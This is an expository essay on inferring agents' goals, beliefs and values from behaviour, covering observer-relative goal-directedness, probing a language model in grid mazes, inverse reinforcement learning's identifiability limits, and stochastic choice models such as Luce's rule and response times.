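The missing cheese and the black hole damage the measure less than they seem to. Both cases score 0, which is correct for a measure of evidence, because nothing the mouse did could have shown what it wanted. MacDermott and colleagues had already written that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is none, and had warned that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. For example, if the observer allows goals that concern only the system's own actions, any system without randomness gets the maximum score. Orseau and colleagues also call the question of whether something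 is an agent "observer-relative".

A score can be relative to a candidate goal without being a matter of opinion. The distance to a village depends on where we measure from, but everyone who measures correctly from the same place gets the same distance. Likewise, everyone who takes getting the cheese as the candidate goal, and describes the mouse's options in the same way, gets 0.19. The objection is much stronger against someone who takes the highest-scoring candidate to be the mouse's real goal, since they may never have thought of a better candidate.

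Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that observers also create agents by deciding where a system ends. Her example is a box of gas with two chambers and a demon at a door between them. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the gas is on the left. If we leave the demon out of the system, the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking, because it ends up on the left however it starts. If we include the demon and its memory, the apparent goal disappears, because the memory still records where each molecule began. Samengo attributes a goal wherever many starting states lead to a few final ones, so her criterion would also attribute a goal to a ball in a bowl. But narrower definitions, such as those based on error correction, also depend on boundaries, since a torpedo's rudder corrects errors only if we count the sensors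 as part of the same system.

Other researchers have looked for goal-directedness inside the system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a way of behaving is under two methods of producing it, such as optimising a randomly chosen goal and choosing behaviour at random. In a rough version of this for language models, they trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model was scored during training on every word of each text or only one. The classifier also worked on models trained on a different set of problems.

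Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave such traces. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its connection strengths. Xu and Rivera used a network's activity instead, so this result doesn't refute theirs. But Xu and Rivera's classifier may have detected something other than a goal, because how often a model is scored during training is only loosely related to whether it has one.

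### A language model in a maze

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing that goal or because it lacks the skill, and it is often impossible to tell which from behaviour alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore combined behavioural tests with evidence from inside the system in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it tried to reach a goal square, one move at a time, in a grid written out as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense mazes.

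The model made more mistakes as the grids became larger and denser. In one set of runs, 97 per cent of its moves on the smallest grids were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. The researchers then reflected or rotated the grids, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which makes the task harder. They found no significant difference, so the model was probably responding to where the goal was and not just following a habit such as moving right.

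They also added a key to some grids. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learnt to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who had seen only the grids with doors could not have known that the model was also drawn to keys it didn't need.

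To find out what the model had represented about the grid, the researchers trained small networks, called *probes*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason. The better kind of probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it often missed walls.

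If a move is bad on the real grid but good on the reconstructed map, the model may have pursued the goal with a wrong idea of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of its bad moves were good on the reconstructed map. The figure was 37 per cent in the densest mazes and 88 per cent in the most open grids where it made mistakes. Some of these moves probably fit the map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid.

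Overall, about 83 per cent of the model's moves were best according to the maps, against 87 per cent according to the real grids. Arghal and colleagues think the maps fitted slightly less well because they had reduced a blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several possible positions, the maps fitted better than the real grids, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as good.

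The model's internal activity changed as it reasoned. Afterwards, the probes recovered only about 60 per cent of the grid, but they predicted the next move 66 per cent of the time, up from 42 per cent before. It is less clear whether the model uses the information that the probes find. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the places where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves.

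Even so, the probes provide a check that Dennett's and Davidson's interpreters lack. An interpreter can excuse almost any failure by attributing a false belief, and a probe can look for other evidence that the model holds that belief. But these probes were better suited to finding the model's beliefs about the grid than its goals, since the researchers had already told it which square to reach. The best evidence that something else attracted it came from its behaviour, when it went after keys it didn't need.

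## Can values be separated from beliefs and skill?

The language model that collected useless keys may have valued them, believed it needed them, or planned badly. A record of behaviour usually fits many combinations of an agent's values, beliefs and skill. Decision theorists have studied the simplest version of this problem, in which the agent makes no mistakes and only its values and beliefs are unknown.

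### A bet on the weather

Anna does not mind whether she gets a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains tomorrow or one that pays 100 dollars if it stays dry. She may think rain has a probability of one half and value money equally in either weather. Or she may put the probability at two thirds and value money half as much when it rains, perhaps because she wants to spend it at an outdoor market. To check the second case, let 100 dollars have utility 1 on a dry day and ½ on a wet one, and let winning nothing have utility 0 on either. The rain ticket is then worth ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ to her, and the dry ticket is worth ⅓ × 1 = ⅓.

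More bets on the weather won't help, because Anna's choices depend only on her probability for each kind of weather multiplied by the utility of the prize in that weather. If an observer replaces her probability p(s) for state s with any other probability q(s) above zero, he can make up for it by changing her utilities to

u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s) / q(s),

and every bet keeps the same expected utility. New evidence doesn't help either. Suppose Anna sees dark clouds, which she thinks are three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. If her odds on rain were 1 to 1, they become 3 to 1. If they were 2 to 1, they become 6 to 1, but money is then worth half as much to her in the rain. Either way, the rain ticket is now worth three times as much to her as the dry one.

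This limits what Savage's theorem recovers. Anna ranks results the same way in every state, as Savage required, because she prefers 100 dollars to nothing in any weather. But to recover her real beliefs, we also need 100 dollars to be worth the same *amount* to her in every state. The theorem gives her a probability of one half for rain because only that probability fits her choices if the value of money doesn't depend on the weather. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that choices can test whether any description with constant utilities fits them, but that testing whether this description is the true one requires other data.

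A behaviourist could reply that Anna's probability for rain is just the number that fits her bets when we hold the value of money constant. That definition works for predicting her bets. But a friend who asks Anna whether to take an umbrella wants to know how likely she thinks rain is, and that may not be one half.

An observer could find out more by showing her a forecast that she trusts completely. If the forecast puts the chance of rain at one half and she is still indifferent between the tickets, money is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. If she now prefers the dry ticket, money is worth less to her in the rain. The observer can try other forecasts on other days until he finds one that leaves her indifferent. If that forecast puts the chance of rain at two thirds, she also believed it was two thirds at the start, provided the value of money to her in each kind of weather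 hasn't changed.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes a less direct method. It uses a *proxy*, an event that matters to Anna only through its connection with the weather, such as whether the barometer in the town hall falls overnight. The observer offers her a choice between 100 dollars if it rains and the barometer has fallen, and 100 dollars if it rains and a spinner lands on red. Both bets pay only if it rains, so the lower value of money in the rain affects them equally. If she is indifferent when red has a chance of 0.9, she thinks the barometer falls before nine wet days in ten. Similar bets for dry days might give 0.3.

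Suppose Anna also knows from the town's records that the barometer falls on seven nights in ten. Her probability p for rain then has to satisfy

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.7,

which gives p = ⅔. If she had thought rain only as likely as not, she should have expected the barometer to fall on six nights in ten. The calculation assumes that her beliefs fit together, and people who are good at each of these judgements separately may still be bad at combining them.

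### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Anna at least does what she thinks is best. People also forget things, miscalculate and give in to temptation, so how rational they are is another unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could work out what somebody wants without knowing this. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers people's goals from their behaviour.

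The imagined observer knows more than any real observer could. He knows a person's *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and how the world responds to her actions. He then tries to split the policy into a *reward*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and mistakes.

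Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward is compatible with any policy. Their short proof pairs the reward with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the behaviour in question. There are also less trivial ways to split behaviour into a planner and a reward, and the table gives three for a customer who always takes rye bread when she could have white.

| Planner | Reward for rye | Reward for white |
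|---|---|---|
| Always picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Picks rye whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

So the customer could be a perfect maximiser who likes rye or a perfect minimiser who hates it. A realistic description of somebody's wants and weaknesses can be reversed in the same way. We reverse the sign of everything she wants and add a planner that reverses the signs back before doing anything else. Watching her in new situations cannot show which description is right, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

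The choice between these splits matters to anybody who wants to help her, because a helper who took her for a minimiser would bring her white bread. If every reward remains possible, a cautious compromise isn't safe either, because whatever the helper does, under some reward it will fall short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst helper could.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not reliably pick out a sensible split. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives back the policy, so every split contains the policy and none can be much simpler than it. The splits in the table need hardly anything beyond the policy. For example, a program can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else,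 and then pick the action with the highest reward. Such splits are always among the simplest, and reversing all the signs in a more sensible split barely changes the length of its program.

This argument assumes a programming language in which operations like "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short. We could invent a language in which the correct split is written as a single character, but only if we already knew which split was correct. Occam's razor also fails to identify the correct split if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

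Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct split is much more complex than the simplest ones. They point out that a full account of somebody's mistakes needs many exact numbers. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the correct split seems to contain information that the policy doesn't.

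This is the weakest part of their case, because a description can contain more information than the behaviour it produces and still be the shortest way to produce it. From the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, we could work out what would have happened if things had started differently, which we could not do from a bare record of events. Yet those laws and that starting state may be the shortest way to generate the record. If a woman's wants and habits produce her choices, a program that imitates those wants and habits may likewise be the shortest way to generate her choices. But simplicity would not clearly rule out the program's mirror image, since "minimise this loss" is no longer than "maximise this benefit".

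Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must already share these assumptions.

The choice of assumption makes a practical difference even when people state their preferences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Most viewers would probably prefer the second clip. An observer who assumes that viewers add up the good and bad events within each clip would have to conclude that they don't much mind a scrape. An observer who assumes that viewers judge how good the driving is can conclude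 that they mind scrapes but mind crashes more.

When Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a simple delivery game, the assumption about good decisions predicted their answers better. But that assumption requires people to recognise a good decision, and they are less likely to do so when they know little about the task.

### The same agent in two worlds

If the observer does assume a planner, he can recover a lot. Suppose a pianist has a concert tomorrow and can either practise tonight or watch television. Let d be how much more he enjoys practising than watching television, which may be a negative number, and let g be how much better tomorrow will be for him if he has practised and the concert goes ahead. The chance that it goes ahead is q. The observer treats the pianist as a noisy maximiser, who usually does what is better for him. In a common version of this assumption,

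ln [P(practise) / P(television)] = d + qg.

Suppose the pianist practises on half of the evenings when q is 0.9. This one set of conditions gives one equation, d + 0.9g = 0, with two unknowns. He may not care about either practice or concerts (d = 0, g = 0), or he may dislike practice (d = −4.5) and badly want to play well (g = 5).

The observer then watches evenings when the concert has only an even chance of going ahead. A pianist who cared about neither thing would practise half the time, but this one practises on only 12 per cent of these evenings, so d + 0.5g = −2. Subtracting this from the earlier equation gives 0.4g = 2, so g is 5 and d is −4.5.

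Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this for agents who make long series of decisions. When an observer knows how often an agent takes each action in each state, but has watched it under only one set of conditions, he can choose any function v to stand for how good each state's prospects are. Exactly one reward then fits:

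f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The discount factor γ is the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later, and λ measures how noisy its choices are. We can infer from the choices how good each action is overall compared with the others, but not how much of that value comes from the action itself and how much from what follows.

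Observing behaviour under a second set of conditions can supply the missing information. The observer might see the agent act where its actions have different effects, as with the less certain concert, or see an agent who has the same rewards but cares less about the future. Cao and colleagues proved that either can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The constant doesn't matter here, because adding 3 to the reward for every action in every state wouldn't change the agent's choices.

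The two sets of conditions have to differ in a way that separates present rewards from future ones. If practice made no difference to how the pianist played, the observer would learn nothing from changing the pianist's attitude to the future. The observer also has to know γ, λ and the effects of each action, and the rewards have to stay the same. Small differences between the conditions magnify the observer's errors. If he misjudges the logarithm on the left of the pianist's equation by 0.1, his estimate of g is wrong by 0.25 when the chances of a concert are 0.9 and 0.5, and by 5 when they are 0.9 and 0.88.

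None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. A pianist who loved practice (d = 4.5), hated playing well (g = −5) and usually did whatever was worse for him would practise exactly as often as the first pianist in every case. The observer can check part of his assumption with a third set of conditions, in which a chance of 0.7 should make the pianist practise on about 27 per cent of evenings. He would know that something in the model was wrong if the pianist practised on 60 per cent, but a result of 27 per cent wouldn't tell him which of the two pianists he was watching.

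### When the goal is known

Economists usually have to work with existing records. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from series of choices. An observer who assumes nothing must infer an agent's rewards, its beliefs about what its actions will lead to, and its discount factor. With ten states and three actions, that means more than 300 unknown numbers, but the agent's choice probabilities supply only 20.

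Economists commonly reduce the unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. An observer of Anna's shopping would assume she knows how often each shop has rye bread. This is reasonable if she has shopped there for years, but the assumption rules out mistakes like that of the diner who wrongly thinks his favourite pizzeria is closed.

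Another common assumption is that one action in each state has a known reward. In a study of people who read fiction in instalments, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up the story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, a model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still predict badly when conditions change. For example, an economist who had watched the pianist only before nearly certain concerts could assume that practice and television were equally pleasant. That would fit the evenings he had seen, but he would wrongly predict that the pianist would practise half the time before a doubtful concert too.

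We can also use a known reward to infer what somebody believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of how professional tennis players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning a game. Anderson and colleagues assumed that winning the game was worth 1 to the server and losing it 0, and they restricted the form his beliefs could take. They could then infer what he expected to happen from his choice of direction at each score.

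Suppose a tennis player keeps serving to his opponent's backhand when he would win more games by serving to the forehand. If he only wants to win, he must be misjudging his chances. If we didn't know what he wanted, the explanation might equally be that he is protecting a sore shoulder.

The assumption about winning is plausible but not certain, because a player who is far ahead in a set may prefer to save his energy in a game he is likely to lose. A coach could test it by showing the server reliable figures for both directions. Once he believes them, he should change his serve if he wants only to win. If he keeps the same serve, he probably wants something else as well, or cannot hit the better serve often enough.

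### Does certainty solve the problem?

Ackoff's remedy was to measure value in situations where a system is certain to get whichever outcome it chooses. An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows both the strength of this remedy and its main difficulty. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a very good hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two tens. She can fold and let him win, or call and compare hands, and she calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them.

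If Alice could see that Bob did not have the tens, we could learn much more from her choice. She would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win. Bob's cards were fixed before she decided, so calling was certain either to win or to lose, but she didn't know which. As in Romeo's case, removing real uncertainty isn't enough, because Alice also has to *know* what each action will lead to.

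People often don't know this even when they could easily find out. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, call it a very strong assumption that people fully know what each option will give them. In their model, finding out takes effort, and people decide how much of it is worth making. Full knowledge is the special case in which information costs nothing or people are already sure of the truth. For two loaves, the model gives

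P(rye) = w e^(r/λ) / [w e^(r/λ) + (1 − w) e^(s/λ)],

where r and s are what rye and white are really worth to the customer, λ is the cost of information, and w is how often she would expect to choose rye before looking at today's loaves.

Suppose rye is better by one unit and λ is 1. A customer who expects to choose the two equally often takes rye 73 per cent of the time. One who expects the rye to be stale, and so has a w of 0.2, takes it only 40 per cent of the time. Both could have had either loaf for certain, and both value rye over white by the same amount. Yet Ackoff's measure would show the first preferring rye and the second preferring white. The baker can check for this by making it easier to learn about the bread, for instance by offering slices to taste. If the second customer then buys rye much more often, her earlier choices partly reflected what she didn't know.

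The subject must also be able to carry out its choice. Ackoff's definition of efficiency allows for differences in ability, such as those between a strong swimmer and a weak one, but not for slips in choosing the course of action itself. If a man buys bread from a machine, wants rye a fraction v of the time, and presses the wrong button a fraction e of the time, he gets rye with probability

v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e.

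A man who gets rye 80 per cent of the time might always want it but fail to get it once in five tries, or he might want it 80 per cent of the time and always get what he wants.

An experimenter can measure the slips separately by using a known goal, as in the tennis study. He could pay the man five pounds each time he gets a loaf that the experimenter names. For the goat that chooses between food and water, he could put food behind one gate and nothing behind the other. If the hungry goat takes the gate with food 95 per cent of the time, it probably goes wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose it then takes food on 70 per cent of occasions when the other gate leads to water. Correcting for its mistakes gives

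0.95v + 0.05(1 − v) = 0.7,

so food has a relative value of about 0.72. This assumes that the goat is no more careless when both gates lead to something it wants.

Some outcomes also change when they become certain. A tennis player who wants to win might well refuse a guaranteed victory against an opponent who had agreed to lose, because she values winning a real contest and a match with a certain result isn't one. An observer who offered her a choice between guaranteed trophies would learn how much she likes trophies, but not how much she values winning a real contest.

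Ackoff's remedy works well for ordinary goods that a subject knows well and can easily get. It doesn't rule out the perfect minimiser, who would take rye under ideal conditions because she hated it. Ackoff rules her out only by defining the value of an outcome as the probability that the system would produce it. He is entitled to that definition, but it means no experiment could show that a system values what it avoids.

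### What each position assumes

The other positions also need assumptions that behaviour doesn't supply. Most of these can be tested one at a time.

| Position | Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback accounts | The system can sense its goal and is strong enough to correct its errors | Make the goal easier to sense or the disturbance weaker |
| Ackoff | The system knows what each action leads to and can carry out its choice | Swap the outcomes, then reward the system for producing a particular one |
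| Savage's decision theory | A prize is worth the same in every state | Use a trusted forecast or a proxy |
| Mentalism | What people say, and other evidence besides choice, shows what they believe | Correct a belief that somebody reports and see whether her choice changes |
| Purpose as the agent's reason | The agent knows her reason and gives it honestly | Remove the reason she gives and see whether she still acts |
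| Interpretationism | The agent is mostly rational and mostly right | Interpret her behaviour in some situations, then predict it in others |

A failed test doesn't always show which assumption is wrong. Suppose a robot doesn't push a heavy box back to its place. It may have no goal for the box, or it may lack the strength. If it pushes a lighter box back, the experimenter can conclude that it lacked the strength to move the heavy one. If it doesn't push that one back either, the experimenter still can't tell, because the robot may be too weak to move even the lighter box.

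The interpretationist's principle of charity rules out perfect minimisers from the start. No prediction could count against this assumption, because a minimiser with reversed wants always acts the same as the corresponding maximiser. Mentalists can look for a difference inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading the program that Alice follows. If it estimates Bob's hand from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she seems to want money. But whoever reads the program has to know which part represents winning, which is much harder to find out in a human brain.

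The tests also depend on one another. The forecast shows what Anna believed about rain only if she trusted it, and the barometer shows this only if her beliefs were consistent. But both assumptions are unlikely to fail in ways that give the same wrong answer. If both methods give two thirds, an observer has good reason to think that she expected rain and that money was worth less to her when it rained.

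## Does frequency of choice measure strength of value?

If a goat is certain to get whichever it chooses, and it chooses food seven times in ten and water the other three, food has a value of 0.7 to the goat in Ackoff's sense. Decision theorists, who infer values from rankings of options and gambles, would say the 0.7 shows at most that the goat ranks food above water.

Ackoff's measure is least informative about people who always make the same choice. Anna always takes rye, so rye has a relative value of 1 to her and the other loaves have a value of 0, whether she cares a great deal about which bread she gets or hardly at all.

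Consistency like this is common. Most of the subjects in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gave the same answers to two questions about snacks in all ten repetitions. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) showed students the same pairs of lotteries four times, and in 81 per cent of cases a student chose the same lottery every time. An observer would have to estimate the relative values of the options in these cases as 1 and 0. That estimate could be wrong, because someone who picks an option with a probability of 0.9 has about a one-in-three chance of picking it ten times in a row.

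### Luce's rule and the logit model

To infer strength from frequency, we need a theory of why choices vary. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a simple one in 1959. Each option x has a positive weight w(x), and a person chooses it from a set S with probability

P(x, S) = w(x) / Σ w(y),

where the sum covers every option y in S. If food has a weight of 7 and water a weight of 3, the goat takes food 70 per cent of the time. If the keeper adds shade, with a weight of 10, the goat takes food 35 per cent of the time and water 15 per cent. Both shares halve, but their ratio stays at seven to three. Ackoff's definition left open whether a new option would change this ratio. Luce's rule says that it won't, a property that economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

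The *logit model* leads to the same rule by another route. Each option has a fixed utility, but on each occasion a random error raises or lowers it, and the person takes whichever option comes out highest. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden showed that if the errors are independent and all follow one particular distribution, the probabilities obey Luce's rule (*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the main steps). The weights are then e^(u(x)/λ), where the noise scale λ measures the typical size of the errors. For two options, this gives

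ln [P(food) / P(water)] = [u(food) − u(water)] / λ.

When the goat splits its choices 70 to 30, the left side is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap in utility is therefore 0.85 if the noise scale λ is 1 and 1.69 if λ is 2, and both fit the split equally well. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) uses the same formula with a precision parameter, 1/λ, which works like the β that described how reliably the mouse went for the cheese.

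The noise can change while tastes stay the same. Suppose the gap is 0.85 and a dog barking outside the pen raises the goat's noise scale from 1 to 2. The goat will now take food only 60 per cent of the time, so the relative value of food falls from 0.7 to 0.6, even though the goat likes food as much as before.

An experimenter can directly set the noise in a language model's choices. The model gives each possible next word a score, and its "temperature" setting serves as λ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats these scores as utilities. At temperatures close to zero, the model nearly always gives the answer with the highest score, so its choices show only how it ranks the answers, even though the scores haven't changed.

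This makes some measurements of strength hard to interpret. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the strength of preferences in 20 language models by how far their choices between two options departed from an even split. More capable models had stronger preferences by this measure, with a correlation of 0.51 for questions from Quora and 0.55 for a set of work tasks. But the more capable models might have had preferences no stronger than the others' and chosen with less noise. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, but we would expect that from either stronger preferences or less noise.

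An observer can still compare gaps in value if the noise stays the same. Suppose the goat, in the same conditions, takes food over water 70 per cent of the time and food over shade 85 per cent of the time. The log odds are 0.85 and 1.73, so on the logit model the gap between food and shade is about twice the gap between food and water, whatever λ is.

### The blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960, and Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) explain his objection with an example about buses in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*. Suppose a commuter drives on half of her working days and takes a red bus on the rest. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare, and she doesn't care about the colour. She will presumably still drive half the time and split the remaining days equally between the buses. The relative value of the red bus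 has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25, though her tastes are the same. Luce's rule predicts that she will use each of the three options a third of the time, so she would drive less often after the blue bus is added, even though it offers her nothing new.

A duplicate can change which outcome has the highest relative value. If the commuter had originally taken the red bus on 60 per cent of days and driven on 40 per cent, adding a duplicate bus would leave the car at 40 per cent and each bus at 30 per cent. In Ackoff's terms, the car would now be her preferred outcome, although she would still take a bus on 60 per cent of days.

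Ackoff could avoid this by treating the two buses as one outcome, "she goes by bus", with a value of 0.6. This is sensible if the buses are the same to her, which an observer could check by withdrawing the blue bus for a month. If she then takes the red bus whenever she would have taken the blue one, it is safe to combine them. A tram that is a little faster than the bus but stops farther from her office is harder to classify. Combining it with the buses would hide a difference that matters to her, while keeping it separate would divide the value of public transport between them.

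### Do people choose more consistently when they care more?

The logit model implies that people should choose more consistently when one option is much better than the other. This is hard to test because we usually have to infer how much better the option is from the choices themselves. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two lines and paying them according to the length of the line they chose, so the longer line was always the better choice. People's choices changed gradually as the difference in length grew.

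Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues looked for the same pattern where people's tastes differ. In their first experiment, 103 students in Zurich chose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs four times, in random order. They also chose once from each of 20 other pairs, and the researchers used only these single choices to estimate each student's utilities. This is a good design because the estimate of how strongly a student preferred one lottery to another did not depend on the repeated choices used to measure the student's consistency.

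Some of the 37 pairs came from an earlier experiment that had classed them as hard or easy. On average, students changed their minds at least once on 50 per cent of the hard pairs, whose utilities were close together, but on only 1.5 per cent of the easy ones, whose utilities were far apart. They did so on 16 per cent of 30 new pairs, most of which lay between these extremes. Across all 37 pairs, the average gap in utility correlated at 0.71 with how consistently the students chose.

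The relationship is much weaker for one person and one pair. The gap in utility accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how consistently each student answered each pair. Some of the rest must be measurement error, because four choices measure consistency only very roughly and the utilities are themselves estimates. An observer who compares many people's choices can expect the more consistent answers to come from wider gaps. But if one student picks a lottery three times out of four, the observer shouldn't conclude that the student had little preference between the two.

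The logit model also makes a specific assumption about how errors vary. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, instead assume only that people are more likely to choose options they prefer more strongly. Debreu stated a similar idea precisely in 1958. In his version, a person chooses a over b more often than c over d if and only if the utility gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d. With only a few options, this shows which gaps are larger but not by how much. The lottery experiment supports this modest claim better than it supports the exact logit formula.

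### Deliberate mixing and changing tastes

Noise could explain a split of seven to three, but the goat might also want a mixed diet, in which case none of its choices would be mistakes. To test whether people vary their choices on purpose, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues also let their students choose a mixture directly. For each of the 37 pairs, a student picked one of five urns, which would give the first lottery with a probability of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. The student could have produced any of these proportions earlier, when choosing from the same pair four times. Students picked a mixture of ¼, ½ or ¾ in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total, but their earlier choices matched that mixture in only 15 per cent of those cases.

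In a second experiment, 225 people could leave the choice to a free coin toss. They did so for 4.7 per cent of pairs, and for 5.5 per cent when the researchers halved all the prizes, which brought the lotteries closer in value. In a third, people who could pay for a coin toss did so only 4.5 per cent of the time. Adeney (2026) found in *Motivating Mixtures* that fewer than 15 per cent of observations fitted a real preference for mixtures. So people who vary their choices between lotteries are seldom aiming for a particular proportion. Choices between food and water may be different, because an animal needs both.

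Another possibility is that the goat's tastes change. It may take whatever it wants most on each visit, so that the 0.7 is just the proportion of visits on which it wants food more. Suppose food is worth one unit more than water to the goat on seven days in ten. The other three days are hot, and water is then worth five units more than food. On average, water is worth more by

0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 units,

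even though food has a relative value of 0.7. If the keeper could supply only one of them at this gate, he should supply water.

Choice frequencies may not even show which rankings a person has. Suppose two women always prefer hot drinks to juice. On half of her mornings, the first ranks coffee above tea and orange juice above apple, and on the other half she reverses both rankings. The second ranks coffee above tea and apple juice above orange on half of her mornings, and reverses both on the other half. From any selection of these drinks, the first woman will choose each drink as often as the second does, although they never have the same complete ranking.

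An observer can sometimes learn more from choices between lotteries. In 2006 Gul and Pesendorfer proved that these choices determine how often a person has each ranking, provided every ranking follows expected utility. In *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2026) proves that this remains true if people also give extra weight to disappointing results, but shows that it fails for some broader theories of risk. Even where the theorem holds, an observer can't use it to learn whether the goat wants water on a hot day more than food on a cool one, because each ranking has its own utility scale, from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best.

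### What response times add

The goat that needs water badly on hot days is an example of a general result. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that a person may choose one option more than half the time even though the other has higher underlying utility. Without assumptions about the noise in people's choices, one can infer nothing about their preferences from frequencies alone. They propose replacing some of these assumptions with data on how long people take to choose. Many experiments have found that people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger, whether they are comparing numbers or naming a favourite colour.

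On hot days, then, the goat should go to the water quickly. An observer can time its choices and count how many of each kind it has made within one second, two seconds and so on. If choices of food are at least as numerous as choices of water at every time limit, food must have at least as high an underlying utility as water. In symbols, the condition is

F_water(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_food(t) for every time t,

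where p is the probability that the goat chooses food, F_food(t) is the proportion of its food choices that it makes within time t, and F_water(t) is the same for water.

Suppose the goat makes 100 visits and takes food on 70 of them. If 24 of its water choices but only 14 of its food choices took less than two seconds, the condition fails and the observer can't tell which it prefers. If only 9 of its water choices had been that fast, and food was also ahead at every other time limit, he could conclude that water is not worth more to the goat than food. Apart from some technical conditions, he needs to assume only that larger differences in value lead to faster choices.

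This test gives an order but no measure of strength. To compare strengths, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer also assume that errors are as likely to favour one option as the other by any given amount. They then use the response time at the percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is the proportion of choices that went to the preferred option. Suppose Clara picks rye over sourdough 70 per cent of the time and rye over white 80 per cent of the time. The relevant percentiles of her times for choosing rye are the 43rd against sourdough and the 25th against white. If these times are three seconds and two seconds, the longer time means that she prefers rye to sourdough by less than she prefers it to white. She must therefore prefer sourdough to white, though nobody has offered her that choice.

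Response times can also help separate strength of preference from caution. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a certain amount. If we ignore response times, this model reduces to the logit model, and we can't tell whether a consistent chooser has a strong preference or waits for a lot of evidence. A strong preference should make her choose faster, while waiting for more evidence should slow her down. In an experiment on choices between earlier and later payments, including response times made the predictions more accurate.

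People also become faster with practice, and a goat takes longer to reach water that is farther away, so the observer has to measure the time spent deciding, not walking. Ackoff's measure does not include response times.

### When the best option is the one people choose least

In Masatlioglu and Vu's model, a person thinks carefully with probability α and takes the best option. Otherwise she chooses by Luce's rule, with weights that may reflect how eye-catching the options are rather than how good they are.

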